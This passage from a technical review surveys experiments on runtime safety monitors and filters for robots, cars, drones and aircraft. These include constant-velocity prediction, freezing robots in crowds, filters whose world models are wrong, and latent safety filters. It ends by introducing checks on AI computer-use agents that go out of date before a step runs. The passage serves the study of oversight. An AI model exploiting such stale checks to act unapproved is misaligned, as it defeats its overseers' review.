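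A proof cannot establish whether its assumptions hold in service. The ACAS X theorems assume that pilots accelerate at g/4 when told to and that intruders' acceleration stays within the limit c. If a pilot ignores an advisory, the theorem is still true but does not apply to that flight. A monitor like ModelPlex could detect some violations, for instance by estimating the intruder's acceleration from successive velocities, but only after the intruder had begun to exceed the limit. A proof also cannot determine what c should be. If c is too low, the guarantee lapses whenever an intruder manoeuvres harder than the limit allows, and if it is too high, pilots receive more unnecessary warnings. Designers need recordings of real encounters between aircraft to choose a sensible value.

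## Experiments on predicting how people and vehicles move

Researchers test how much accuracy a monitor loses by assuming that people and vehicles keep the same speed and direction. They record pedestrians and traffic, give a model the first few seconds of each path, and compare its prediction with what happened next. The constant-velocity model does surprisingly well overall, but it does badly in a minority of cases, including the collisions it would miss.

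### The case for a straight line

*What the Constant Velocity Model Can Teach Us About Pedestrian Motion Prediction* (Schöller, Aravantinos and colleagues, 2019) compared the constant-velocity model with neural networks on the two standard collections of pedestrian recordings, ETH and UCY. These cover 1,950 people in five scenes, such as university campuses and pedestrian zones. Each model received eight positions from 3.2 s of a person's walk and predicted the next 4.8 s. The networks were trained on four scenes and tested on the fifth, while the constant-velocity model needed no training.

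The average error is the mean distance between the predicted and true positions over the whole 4.8 s. The final error is the distance at the end.

| Model | Average error | Final error |
|---|---|---|
| Constant velocity (last two positions) | 0.39 m | 0.83 m |
| RED, a recurrent network | 0.44 m | 0.91 m |
| SR-LSTM, a network that also models interactions | 0.45 m | 0.94 m |
| Linear regression | 0.48 m | 0.97 m |
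| Constant acceleration (last three positions) | 0.84 m | 2.11 m |

Some networks produce 20 guesses per person, and researchers score only the closest. Schöller and colleagues gave the constant-velocity model the same advantage by varying its direction at random. Its average error fell to 0.28 m, compared with 0.32 m for Social GAN, a well-known network, although Social GAN did better in three of the five scenes.

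The researchers found three reasons why the networks performed poorly. First, the networks had learned the layout of the training scenes. In four scenes most people walked across the image, but in the fifth, outside a hotel, most walked up or down it. A basic network's average error there fell from 1.59 m to 0.30 m when the researchers gave it relative positions and randomly rotated the training paths. Second, a longer history didn't help. Networks that received only the latest movement did as well as those that received all of them. Third, the networks did no better when the researchers told them exactly where each person's 12 nearest neighbours were about to go.

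With the rotated training paths, RED's average error fell to 0.41 m, only 2 cm worse than the constant-velocity model's. A near-tie is still a good result for a formula that takes one subtraction. In *From Crowd Motion Prediction to Robot Navigation in Crowds*, Poddar, Mavrogiannis and Srinivasa (2023) had people walk around a self-balancing robot in a laboratory. Social GAN predicted their movements about as accurately as it had on recordings, but the robot was no safer or faster than when it used constant velocity.

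The best networks have since become more accurate than the constant-velocity model. *Large Foundation Models for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Driving* (2025), a survey, gives an average error of 0.22 m and a final error of 0.32 m for LMTraj-SUP, a predictor based on a language model, compared with 0.28 m and 0.56 m for the constant-velocity model with varied directions. Figures from different papers are only roughly comparable. *TrajEvo* (2025), which uses a language model to evolve simple prediction rules, reports an average error of 0.52 m for plain constant velocity on the same five scenes, mostly because the result for one scene was much worse. Among the simple rules it compares, the evolved rule came first and constant velocity with varied directions came second, ahead of more elaborate rules. The evolved rule also beat some older networks but did not match the newest.

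The networks' lead also depends on picking the best of 20 predictions. A monitor has no way to pick the right one in advance, and if it guards against all 20, it will raise more false alarms.

### What an average error hides

A model that is off by 0.2 m for 95 pedestrians and by 4 m for five who suddenly step into the road has an average error of 0.39 m, the same as a model that is off by 0.39 m for everyone. Real results show a similar spread. *Safety-oriented pedestrian trajectory prediction at urban intersections using time-to-collision and crossing-zone context* (2026) reports a network with an average error of 0.21 m and an average final error of 0.55 m. In 7,521 cases, its final error was still more than 1 m, enough to place a pedestrian on the kerb instead of in the road.

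The large errors are rare but important for safety. Apart from measurement errors, the constant-velocity model can miss a collision only if somebody turns, brakes or accelerates. These moments are a small part of any journey, and therefore of the data, so they have little effect on the average error.

Rowe, Ethier and colleagues (2022), in *FJMP*, counted difficult cases in two large collections of traffic recordings. They classed two road users as interacting if both passed through the same spot within 2.5 s of each other, and checked how well a constant-velocity assumption predicted where each would end up.

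| | INTERACTION (3 s ahead) | Argoverse 2 (6 s ahead) |
|---|---|---|
| Road users evaluated | 112,994 | 248,719 |
| Interacting | 50,967 | 37,065 |
| Interacting, error under 3 m | 29,890 (59%) | 7,644 (21%) |
| Interacting, error of 5 m or more | 13,069 (26%) | 26,140 (71%) |

Many interacting vehicles simply follow the one in front, and a straight-line prediction works well for them. In each collection, only 11–12% of all evaluated road users are interacting and have errors of 5 m or more. These include drivers who turn across oncoming traffic or give way. The 3 m limit is also generous, since an error of that size can put a car's predicted position in the wrong lane.

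Constant velocity did much worse in Argoverse 2, partly because the predictions extend twice as far ahead, which quadruples the error caused by a steady acceleration. Rowe and colleagues also used each road user's average velocity over the observed period, which lasted 5 s in Argoverse 2 and 1 s in INTERACTION. A car that had just braked would therefore appear faster than it was. A monitor that uses the latest velocity and predicts a second or two ahead would do better.

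Learned models also make larger errors in these cases. Rowe and colleagues' network, which predicts who will give way to whom, had a final error of 1.96 m over all road users in Argoverse 2 (taking the best of six predictions). Its error was 3.84 m for the interacting road users that a constant-velocity model had misplaced by at least 5 m. Compared with a similar network that did not model giving way, its error was 3 cm lower overall but 11 cm lower in these hard cases, so the overall average understated the improvement in them.

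Different models have difficulty with different cases. *On Exposing the Challenging Long Tail in Future Prediction of Traffic Actors* (2021) ranks cases by the error of a Kalman filter, a standard tracking method that here extrapolates in a straight line. *FEND* (2023) applied this ranking to a neural predictor and found that its errors were smaller on the 1% of cases ranked hardest than on the next 4%. A straight-line monitor may therefore catch some of a network's mistakes, even if the network is more accurate on average.

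Past movement is a better guide to future movement when it follows a pattern. Kurtz and Lin (2018), in *Toward Verifiable Real-Time Obstacle Motion Prediction for Dynamic Collision Avoidance*, simulated an obstacle that moved back and forth while drifting slowly downwards. A popular avoidance method, which assumes that obstacles either stand still or use the same method, failed to avoid it. A network that learned the obstacle's pattern during the encounter succeeded.

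### Robots that freeze in crowds

People also move in response to a robot, and a planner that ignores this may find every path blocked. Trautman and Krause called this the freezing robot problem. Suppose three people, each 0.5 m wide, walk side by side towards a robot in a 4 m corridor, evenly spaced. They leave four gaps of about 63 cm, each wide enough for a 50 cm robot. To allow for uncertainty, the monitor widens the space each person might occupy by 20 cm per second on each side. By 0.7 s ahead, none of the predicted gaps is wide enough, so the monitor blocks every way forward.

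More accurate prediction would help this robot, but it wouldn't help one that is 70 cm wide, because that robot fits through none of the gaps even if the monitor knows exactly where everyone intends to walk. In practice, people would shift a few centimetres and let it pass. *Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* (2018) therefore argues that a planner needs a model of how people and robots make room for each other. This is consistent with the finding that knowledge of the neighbours' paths failed to improve predictions, because a shift of a few centimetres barely changes an average error but can determine whether a gap is wide enough.

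A monitor that makes the frozen-environment assumption treats people as fixed obstacles, so it can miss those who are about to walk into the robot's path. It can also raise a false alarm when people are standing across a corridor but would step aside.

*MPPI Planning with Gaussian Based Human Cost Function for Social Navigation* (Mundane, 2026) measured missed failures in a simulated corridor. One controller treated people as fixed obstacles at their current positions, and another predicted their movements over the next 4 s. Each controller ran 100 times at each of three crowd levels.

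| Pedestrians | Fixed obstacles: collisions | With prediction: collisions | With prediction: ran out of time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22% | 0% | 7% |
| 4 | 71% | 0% | 22% |
| 7 | 82% | 0% | 59% |

The 0% is a best case, because the simulated people walked in exactly the straight lines and circles that the controller predicted. The controllers also differed in how they penalised closeness to people, so prediction may not explain all of the difference in results. And since the simulated people never made room for the robot, the experiment does not show how often a real crowd would have let it through.

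According to *Frozone* (2020), it is hard to guarantee that a robot won't freeze above a certain crowd density unless people cooperate. Its method steers the robot away from places where it is likely to get stuck, and aims to reduce freezing at densities of up to one person per square metre. *L2B* (2020) instead lets the robot address people to clear a path.

### Tests in which the traffic reacts

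Recorded traffic cannot react to the vehicle under test. If that vehicle brakes earlier than the original driver did, a replayed car behind it may drive into it. nuPlan, a widely used driving simulator based on real recordings, therefore also has a mode in which the other cars stay in the centre of their lanes and adjust their speed to the car ahead. Pedestrians and cyclists still follow the recording in this mode. *Towards learning-based planning* (2024) explains that this is because their behaviour is hard to model.

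*CaRL* (2025) tested the same planners in replayed and reactive traffic on 1,118 scenarios, scoring them out of 100 on a combination of safety, progress and comfort. PDM-Closed, a rule-based planner that simulates several candidate paths and picks the best, scored over 92 in both kinds of traffic. Planners that had learned by imitating human drivers scored 85–90 in replayed traffic but had trouble adapting to reactive traffic. CaRL's own planner, which learned from rewards, scored 91.3 in replayed traffic and 90.6 in reactive traffic, the highest of the learned planners in each.

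A lower score in reactive traffic may be due to the simulated drivers rather than the planner. The human driver's recorded route scored 93.5 in replayed traffic and 80.3 when the surrounding cars reacted. The simulated drivers followed a crude rule, so they sometimes did things that the real ones had not. Hagedorn, Donkov and colleagues (2025) point out in *When Planners Meet Reality* that such simulated drivers cannot react to vehicles in adjacent lanes, which can hide a planner's weaknesses and bias the rankings.

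Peng, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *nuPlan-R*, replaced this rule with a model trained on human driving and tested eight planners in both kinds of reactive traffic. The ranking changed considerably in difficult scenarios. These are the four planners that scored highest in the learned traffic:

| Planner | Score and rank, rule-based traffic | Score and rank, learned traffic | No major failure, learned traffic |
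|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion-Planner (learned) | 68.8 (3rd) | 75.7 (1st) | 84.2% |
| PlanTF (learned) | 60.3 (5th) | 73.4 (2nd) | 79.4% |
| PDM-Hybrid (mostly rules) | 76.1 (1st) | 67.4 (3rd) | 80.2% |
| PDM-Closed (rules) | 75.2 (2nd) | 67.3 (4th) | 80.9% |

The two PDM planners build on the same car-following rule that controls the simulated cars in the older test. Because that test shared the planners' simplification, it could not measure how much the simplification hurt their performance. In randomly chosen scenarios, where complicated encounters are rarer, the PDM planners stayed in the top two places in both kinds of traffic.

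The last column, which is more favourable to simple rules, gives the share of difficult scenarios without a severe collision, a departure from the road, wrong-way driving or a near-complete lack of progress. PDM-Closed came second on this measure, ahead of PlanTF, but it reached an acceptable level on every core measure in 47% of scenarios, against 67% for PlanTF. The learned traffic may also suit learned planners, since both imitate human drivers. The human driver's recorded route did score much better in the learned traffic (85.9, up from 68.8), which suggests that this traffic is more realistic. But only the cars that interacted most with the test vehicle used the learned model. The rest followed the recording, which would also have helped the human's route.

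Other drivers' reactions also affect which predictor is best. *What Truly Matters in Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving?* (Tran, Wu and colleagues, 2023) tested ten predictors, including constant velocity, with two planners in a simulator. How well the car drove correlated strongly with a predictor's accuracy while it was helping to control the car, but not with its accuracy on recorded data. The two accuracies differ because each predictor makes the car behave differently, and other drivers respond to that. When time for each decision was limited, a predictor's usefulness depended on both its accuracy and how quickly it ran.

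### Lowering confidence when a person deviates

A monitor can also keep a simple model and continually check whether the person's movement fits it. *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions* (Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) does this for a small drone that flies around a walking person. The monitor widens its prediction only when the person does something unexpected, whereas the proof for aircraft whose intruder may manoeuvre freely allows for every permitted manoeuvre from the start.

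1. The monitor assumes that the person is walking directly to a known destination. It gives each possible step a score Q, which is minus the sum of the step's length and the distance that would then remain.
2. It converts the scores into probabilities, with P(step) proportional to e^(βQ). The number β expresses confidence in the model. If β is large, the person will almost certainly take the most direct step. If it is close to zero, all steps are about equally likely.
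3. It observes the person's actual step and updates its belief about β. Values that made the step likely gain weight, and the others lose it.
4. It predicts the person's future positions with each value of β, weights the predictions by its belief, and rejects any drone position with more than a 1% chance of a collision.

Suppose the destination is 5 m ahead, the person can take a 1 m step in any of four directions, and β is either 10 or 0.05. Fisac and colleagues compared their method with these two fixed settings.

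| Step | Q | Probability if β = 10 | Probability if β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward | −5.00 | 99.997% | 26.3% |
| Left | −6.10 | 0.0017% | 24.9% |
| Right | −6.10 | 0.0017% | 24.9% |
| Back | −7.00 | almost 0% | 23.8% |

The monitor is initially 99% sure that β is 10, so it puts the probability of a step to the left at

0.99 × 0.000017 + 0.01 × 0.249 ≈ 0.25%.

This is below the 1% limit, so the drone may fly just to the person's left. If the person then steps left, the monitor's belief that β is 10 falls to

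(0.99 × 0.000017) / (0.99 × 0.000017 + 0.01 × 0.249) ≈ 0.7%.

The probability of another step to the left is now about 25%, and the monitor keeps the drone away from that side. Confidence returns more slowly, and after four steps forward the probability that β is 10 is back to only 58%. The real system uses about ten values of β and gradually gives less weight to old observations.

Fisac and colleagues recorded 48 walks by 16 people and simulated a drone flying among them. When people walked straight to a known destination, the adaptive monitor did about as well as the two fixed settings. When people had to avoid a coffee spill that the drone did not know about, the adaptive monitor generally kept the drone farther from them than either fixed setting did, and the drone also reached its goal sooner. When people walked to an unknown destination, the adaptive monitor kept the drone at a similar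 distance, but the drone was several seconds faster.

*A Scalable Framework For Real-Time Multi-Robot, Multi-Human Collision Avoidance* (2018) later extended the method to several robots and people, and *Reachability-Based Confidence-Aware Probabilistic Collision Detection in Highway Driving* (2023) extended it to motorway traffic. *Fast Confidence-Aware Human Prediction via Hardware-accelerated Bayesian Inference for Safe Robot Navigation* (2026) used hardware acceleration to speed up the calculation.

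The monitor still misses the first deviation. In the example, the drone could have been to the person's left when the person stepped there. The more predictably someone has behaved, the closer the monitor lets the drone get, and the less prepared it is for a sudden change. Even the widened prediction covers only movements that the model includes. The model estimates walking speed from recent measurements, so a person who starts running can leave the predicted region before the estimate is updated.

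The 1% limit is also looser than it appears because, to save time, the monitor uses the highest collision probability at any single moment instead of the probability for the whole flight. If the drone faced an independent 0.9% risk at each of ten moments, the total risk would be 8.6%, yet the monitor would approve the flight. Fisac and colleagues acknowledge that the estimate is optimistic, but note that the drone keeps replanning and can change course as the risk grows. They also assume that the person does not react to the drone, which their simulations could not test because the people were recorded without a drone present.

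### Prediction errors and accidents

A low prediction error is weak evidence that a monitor would rarely fail to prevent an accident, partly because the recordings contain too few people. If one pedestrian in 10,000 does something that would make a monitor fail, there is an 82% chance that none of the 1,950 people in the ETH and UCY recordings does it. Those recordings also come largely from places without cars, where an abrupt turn has few consequences.

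Displacement error also ignores direction. Predicting that a pedestrian will be 1 m too close to a car's path may cause a false alarm, and predicting 1 m too far from it may cause a miss, but both errors add the same amount to the average. The benchmarks also supply everyone's past positions, so they do not test whether a vehicle can detect and correctly identify a pedestrian, which was a problem in the fatal 2018 crash in Tempe, Arizona.

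Simulated driving comes closer to measuring safety but often relies on substitutes for accidents. Tran and colleagues counted how often the car came within 1 m of another road user, because one of their planners rarely caused a collision. *Measuring What Matters* (Da, Isele and colleagues, 2025) proposes scoring predictors on their accuracy and on whether they cover all the directions in which a neighbour might move, with the balance depending on how critical the situation is. In simulations based on real recordings, this score matched driving performance better than the usual error measures did. It has not been tested as a predictor of accident rates on real roads.

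## Experiments on safety filters whose model is wrong

Researchers can test a safety filter by deliberately making the world differ from its model, for example by making a race track more slippery than the model allows for. In each run, the machine finishes its task safely, breaks a safety rule, or breaks no rule but doesn't finish because the filter held it back. Researchers count the unfinished runs separately to measure how often the filter's caution keeps the machine from finishing.

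### Less grip than the model allows for

Borquez and Fisac (2026), in *Confidence-Modulated Safety Filtering for End-to-End Policies*, simulated a small race car driven by a neural network. The car's filter calculates how much clearance h the car would keep if it braked now, with the wheels straight or turned fully to either side, and uses the best of the three. It then adjusts the network's command so that

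h(next step) ≥ (1 − γ)·h(now).

The setting γ is the largest fraction of the clearance that can be lost in one step, so the filter intervenes early at γ = 0.08 and late at γ = 0.55. The filter's model had a friction coefficient of 1.05. Borquez and Fisac ran 60 laps per setting at this friction and another 60 at 0.6, without changing the model. The lower friction makes stopping distances 75% longer.

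| Filter | Friction 1.05: completed / crashed | Lap time | Friction 0.6: completed / timed out / crashed | Lap time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15 / 45 | 23.6 s | 0 / 0 / 60 | – |
| Early (γ = 0.08) | 60 / 0 | 31.4 s | 60 / 0 / 0 | 31.3 s |
| Late (γ = 0.55) | 60 / 0 | 30.4 s | 48 / 2 / 10 | 31.9 s |
| Variable γ | 60 / 0 | 30.2 s | 60 / 0 / 0 | 30.8 s |

When the model was right, the late setting was as safe as the early one and a second faster per lap. When the model was wrong, the late setting let the car crash in one lap out of six. The early setting still prevented every crash because its spare clearance was enough to make up for the error, even though the filter's proof no longer applied.

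The variable setting makes the filter more cautious when the driving network is in unfamiliar conditions. A second network scores how closely the current sensor readings resemble those from the training tracks, and a low score reduces γ. This caused no unfinished laps, but the score does not measure friction. It fell at sharp corners because the training tracks had only gentle ones, and sharp corners happened to be where the lost grip mattered. On a slippery but familiar bend, the score would stay high and the filter would intervene late.

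A filter with a wrong model can still be much better than none. *Neural Integral Control Barrier Functions for Agile Collision Avoidance* (2026) describes a test on 16 obstacle layouts, with friction reduced from the 1.0 in the training data to 0.7. The planner alone was unsafe on seven layouts and reached its goal on six. With the filter, it was unsafe on one and reached its goal on 11. The planner relied on the same outdated friction value, and its performance deteriorated more than the filter's.

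Other filters use models that leave out the machine's physical limits. In *Layered Safety* (2026), researchers rolled balls at a four-legged robot at up to 1.5 m/s. One fast filter used a model in which the robot could change velocity instantly. It failed because of this error combined with its inability to plan ahead. Pairing it with a slower filter that plans ahead gave the highest success rate in every experiment.

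### Simulating the fallback before every step

The Black-Box Simplex architecture of Mehmood and colleagues can use an unverified fallback because it checks a complete escape plan before every step:

1. The main controller proposes a command.
2. The fallback controller produces a plan that begins with this command and ends in a state the system can safely maintain, such as standing still.
3. The monitor simulates the whole plan. If every state is safe, the plan replaces the one in memory.
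4. The system carries out the next command of the plan in memory. This is the main controller's command if the new plan passed, and otherwise the next step of the last plan that did.

If the system starts with a safe plan, it always has one, because the monitor only replaces a safe plan with another safe plan. Mehmood and colleagues prove that the system therefore stays safe even if both controllers are faulty. A simulation that takes too long is also harmless, because the system continues with the old plan.

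Mehmood and colleagues tested Black-Box Simplex on simulated F-16 aircraft that flew towards each other from the edge of a circle. The fallback was a set of neural networks that approximate ACAS Xu, the version of ACAS X for unmanned aircraft. These networks were a poor match for the task because their designers had mostly analysed encounters between two aircraft and expected an aircraft to start turning at once, whereas an F-16 has to roll first. The researchers compared the smallest separation between aircraft when using the networks alone and when using Black-Box Simplex, which had to keep the aircraft at least 1,500 ft apart.

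| Aircraft | Networks alone | Black-Box Simplex |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 175 ft | 1,602 ft |
| 4 | 5,342 ft | 1,600 ft |
| 7 | 277 ft | at least 1,500 ft |
| 15 | collision | 1,500.5 ft |

With four aircraft, both methods were safe, but the networks alone caused much larger detours. In another test, 12 simulated robots crossed a circle. The monitor rejected ten plans, and all the robots reached their targets while staying at least 1.724 units apart, just above the required minimum of 1.7.

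These narrow margins are possible because the same equations governed both the simulated machines and the monitor's predictions. The 15 aircraft had half a foot to spare, a distance that an F-16 at the test speed covers in less than a thousandth of a second. If the model is wrong, the plan in memory does not protect the machine, because the monitor checked that plan with the same model. For example, the car on ice is 50 m from the obstacle and moving at 20 m/s. In a simulation with dry-road friction, the car drives on for a tenth of a second and still stops with more than 20 m to spare, so the monitor accepts the plan. On ice that plan would fail, and so would the previous one, because it also ends in braking.

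Mehmood and colleagues acknowledge that both the method and proofs made in advance need an accurate model. If the designer can set reliable limits on the errors, the monitor can calculate every position the system might reach. This calculation took about 2 ms for seven robots.

Detailed simulation also takes time. On a laptop, the F-16 model ran 55 times faster than real time for one aircraft. If one processor simulated all 15 in turn, it could simulate only about 7 s ahead in the 2 s between decisions, but the aircraft start almost a minute's flight from the centre of the circle.

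### Filters built on learned world models

Latent safety filters assess safety from a compressed form of camera images, called the latent state. They often use a world model to predict how an action will change this state. A second network learns a safety score from runs simulated by the world model, and the fallback takes over when the predicted score drops below a threshold. If the world model wrongly predicts that dangerous actions end safely, the safety score will be too high.

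*ICAT* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found that video-generating world models often understate or omit the severe consequences of hazardous actions. Planning can make this worse. The survey *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that a planner searching for the best predicted outcome tends to select actions whose outcomes the model overestimates.

Cao and Bansal (2026), in *When World Models Lie*, trained a world model on 1,500 runs of a simulated car and then added a slippery zone that made the car travel 1.5 times as fast. In the encounter they analyse, three existing filters let the car hit an obstacle:

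- LatentSafe has no means of adapting to a wrong model.
- UNISafe, introduced in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters* (2025), trains several predictors and treats a situation as unsafe if they disagree too much. Here they agreed on the same wrong speed, and their disagreement stayed below the threshold until the collision.
- ACoFi checks whether successive safety scores are consistent with each other. They were, because they came from the same wrong model.

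*The Posterior–Prior Epistemic Gap* reports a similar weakness in a planner for simulated driving. Disagreement between the planner's predictors had an AUROC of 0.52 for identifying obstacles that the world model had lost. AUROC is the probability that a signal ranks a random dangerous case above a random safe one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

Cao and Bansal's own filter instead measures how far each predicted latent state is from the one computed from the next camera images. Recent distances determine a radius, which grows when the predictions are poor. The filter then finds the lowest safety score within this radius of the next predicted state, and triggers the fallback if that score is below a threshold. With a threshold of 0.15, for example, a predicted state that scores 0.4 still triggers the fallback if a state within the radius scores 0.1. In the slippery zone the prediction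 error rose sharply, and the filter steered the car away in time.

They also simulated a robot arm that had to place a globe on a shelf without toppling a vase. When the world model had only its natural errors, their filter had the fewest failures and a success rate comparable to the others. They then disturbed the model by changing the length of its time steps or delaying its camera images. Under these disturbances, their filter had the highest success rate and far fewer failures than LatentSafe and ACoFi. UNISafe had the fewest failures, but it often classified ordinary states as unfamiliar and stalled the arm, leaving many tasks unfinished.

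Correcting for observed error also left more tasks unfinished, though fewer than UNISafe did. The fallback moved the arm away from the vase, but the main controller had not been trained to resume from there. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) describes the same problem in a block-stacking task. The filter reliably enforced the required order, but often left the gripper where a controller with a fixed plan could not pick up the next block. Some tasks therefore go unfinished because the main controller cannot resume after the filter intervenes, and better recovery could reduce their number.

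In 480 runs on a real robot arm, Cao and Bansal replayed movements that threw a tomato toward a bin. Half of the throws would miss without a filter. They compared their own filter with three existing ones, including UNISafe. When the arm jerked the tomato out of its dustpan, their filter and UNISafe prevented many of the misses, while the other two prevented few. When camera images were delayed by two-thirds of a second, the best of the three existing filters prevented half as many misses as theirs. Because the movements were replayed, UNISafe's interventions could not lead the arm into further unfamiliar states, so this test could not reproduce the stalling seen in simulation.

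Their filter took 40 ms per step, within the 67 ms available, while the others took 17–18 ms. It reacts only after a prediction has failed, so it cannot detect a hidden variable that does not affect the observations. A faulty sensor or an outside disturbance can also produce the same large error as a wrong model, as Spotorno, Fröhlich and Campos (2026) note in *Certifiable State Integrity Should Be Built from Local Validity, Not Global Scale*.

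### Unobserved and unforeseeable dangers

*How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) describes two ways a filter can fail. In an estimation gap, the filter can't detect that something is already wrong, and in a prediction gap, it detects a failure only once it has happened. The researchers created an example of each with a real robot arm.

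To test the estimation gap, the arm held a pan of wax over a hotplate and had to lift it before the wax reached 72 °C. Temperature is hard to judge from colour images. A simple classifier was 87% accurate at judging from them whether the wax was too hot, but its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on safe and on overheated wax, was only 63%. With thermal images, its balanced accuracy was 98%.

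The filter that used only colour images failed to lift the pan in 17 of 20 trials, while the one that also had thermal images lifted it every time. The colour-only filter intervened at a lower temperature on average than the other filter, so it did not intervene too late. But its fallback then left the pan where it was, because it had been trained in a world model that did not reliably predict that lifting the pan would help.

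Kim and colleagues corrected this by training a world model to reconstruct thermal images from colour ones. The resulting filter needed no thermal camera once trained and lifted the pan in all 20 trials. Training did not add temperature information to the colour images, so this filter intervened earlier and at more variable temperatures than the filter with a thermal camera.

In the test of the prediction gap, the arm tilted an opaque bottle that was either empty or full of rice. A camera can record a spill but can't show beforehand whether one will happen. In 50 trials with a full bottle, the camera-only model assigned a failure probability below 20% to more than half of the movements that caused a spill. A model that also used a touch sensor on the gripper made this mistake once.

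To remedy this, Kim and colleagues made the threshold stricter, setting it so that about 12% of spills would get through. With touch, the filter could allow any movement with a predicted failure probability below 24%, but with the camera alone the limit had to be 2%. They then ran 50 new trials with each kind of bottle.

| | Camera only | Camera and touch |
|---|---|---|
| Full bottle: rice spilled | 14% | 14% |
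| Empty bottle: harmless pour blocked | 82% | 40% |

Wan and colleagues proved that if the two situations look identical, the miss rate and the false-alarm rate must add up to at least 100%. With the camera alone they add up to 96%, which is within the sampling error of 50 trials, so a better threshold would not have helped much. The touch sensor reduced the sum to 54% by providing the information the camera lacked.

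Information can also disappear after a sensor has captured it. In *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026) simulated a ball that had to roll through a maze without touching the walls or a randomly placed block. The camera images showed the block, but the world model's encoder discarded it. They compared filters that used this encoder with filters that used a version also trained on safety labels and filters that used a separate encoder trained only on safety labels. They set each filter's threshold to let through about 2% of dangerous actions.

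| Filter | Goals reached | Stopped before the goal | Touched a wall | Touched the block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72% | 0% | 37% | 11% |
| World model's encoder | 39% | 61% | 1% | 3% |
| Same, with safety labels | 32% | 68% | 0% | 1% |
| Separate safety encoder | 72% | 22% | 6% | 1% |
| True positions (for comparison) | 74% | 22% | 3% | 0% |

The first two columns of results cover the 109 episodes in which the ball could reach the goal, and the last two cover all 150.

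With the world model's encoder, the filter stopped the ball in most episodes, because it could meet its 2% target for missed dangers only by also blocking many safe actions. The target was an average over all dangers, so a designer who checked only the overall miss rate would not notice that this filter missed more of the dangers caused by the block. On recorded actions, it let through 15% of them, while the filter with the separate encoder let through 3%.

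Mootz and colleagues also tested the filters on 600 pairs of scenes in which only the block's position differed, so that the same action was safe in one and dangerous in the other. The filter with the world model's encoder distinguished none of the pairs. Adding safety labels raised the share to 10%, and the separate encoder distinguished 86%.

### Repeated collisions and first collisions

Past collisions are an easy way to learn about obstacles that a model has missed. In *Successful but Unsafe*, Pham, Luong and Le (2026) studied six published AI agents that follow written directions through simulated buildings. Simulators usually let an agent slide along a wall after hitting it, and under this rule 39–57% of each agent's successful runs included a collision. When Pham and colleagues made collisions block movement instead, success rates fell by 12–36 percentage points, because agents kept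 pushing against the same obstacle.

They then tested which signals could predict a collision within the next three moves. The movement signal indicated whether the agent had returned to a position and heading from which an earlier step had failed. The depth signal measured the clearance ahead from depth-camera images. The third kind of signal came from the agent's own scores for its possible moves.

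| Signal | AUROC, all decisions | AUROC, where the agent had not been stuck before |
|---|---|---|
| Past movement | 0.86–0.98 | not applicable |
| Depth | 0.76–0.83 | 0.71–0.85 |
| Agent's own scores | 0.30–0.67 | 0.48–0.65 |

Past movement predicted repeated collisions almost perfectly. For one agent, all 28,428 steps that past movement flagged ended in a collision. But past movement cannot predict the first collision at a new place. Depth was much more useful for predicting those than the agent's own scores.

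Pham and colleagues built a guard from these two signals. It blocks a forward step if the same step has failed before, or if the depth image shows less than 5 cm of clearance. It then turns the agent to the nearest clear heading, moves it one step and returns control. After three depth-based blocks in a row it lets flagged steps through, so that it does not trap the agent. These are the results when collisions blocked movement:

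| Agent | Success without → with guard | Success with no collision | Collision steps per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETP-R1 | 50.5% → 57.4% | 29.1% → 39.2% | 18.1 → 3.2 |
| ETPNav | 41.5% → 52.2% | 28.3% → 37.9% | 21.1 → 3.0 |
| OmniNav | 31.4% → 60.7% | 16.2% → 27.0% | 18.7 → 7.1 |
| StreamVLN | 27.7% → 50.1% | 22.8% → 29.7% | 201.5 → 6.8 |
| CMA | 12.1% → 24.7% | 9.3% → 12.7% | 299.8 → 6.3 |

Here, the guard made agents safer and also helped them finish more tasks, mainly by freeing those that had become stuck. For ETP-R1, for example, it turned 173 failures into successes, but also 46 successes into failures. When agents could slide along walls, the guard had little effect on success rates, but it still raised the share of collision-free successes by 4–12 percentage points.

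In tests with ETP-R1, using past movement alone raised the success rate to 57.6%, but the share of collision-free successes stayed at 29.1%. Using depth alone raised the success rate only to 52.9%, but brought the share of collision-free successes to 39.2%, matching the full guard. With perfect knowledge of the obstacles, the same guard reached a success rate of 62.6% and a collision-free share of 61.3%. Most of the room for improvement is therefore in predicting first collisions. Across the agents, about half of the remaining collisions happened during the guard's own escape moves, at boundaries the depth camera did not show.

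### What a few dozen trials can establish

Kim and colleagues needed only 20 trials per filter to show that thermal images mattered, because the effect was large. The pan was lifted in 3 trials without the images and in all 20 with them. The friction test on 16 layouts was less conclusive, because a difference between seven unsafe layouts and one would arise by chance about 7% of the time if the filter had no effect.

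These experiments give only weak evidence that accidents are rare. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) reports ten trials in which pedestrians deliberately crossed a robot's path and the robot avoided them every time. Even if the trials were independent, the true collision rate could be as high as 26% (at 95% confidence). The filter's safety score also became slightly negative as the pedestrians passed, possibly because its model ignored wheel slip. The designers had added 5 cm to the sizes of the robot and the pedestrians during training, which may have compensated for the error, but the trials included no comparison without this padding.

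Simulations allow many more trials, but they contain only the errors that somebody programmed. Pham and colleagues ran each agent through 1,839 episodes, but their simulator had no moving people and did not measure how hard collisions were. Real machines can also differ from their models more than a simulation suggests, as happened with the delivery robot that Jäger and colleagues tested.

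## Experiments on checks that go out of date before the action

An AI agent working on a computer reads a screen, file or database, takes some seconds to choose its next step, and then carries it out. A monitor may check the step first, or a person may approve a preview of it. Either approval relies on the frozen-environment assumption, so it can be wrong if another person or program changes something relevant before the step runs.

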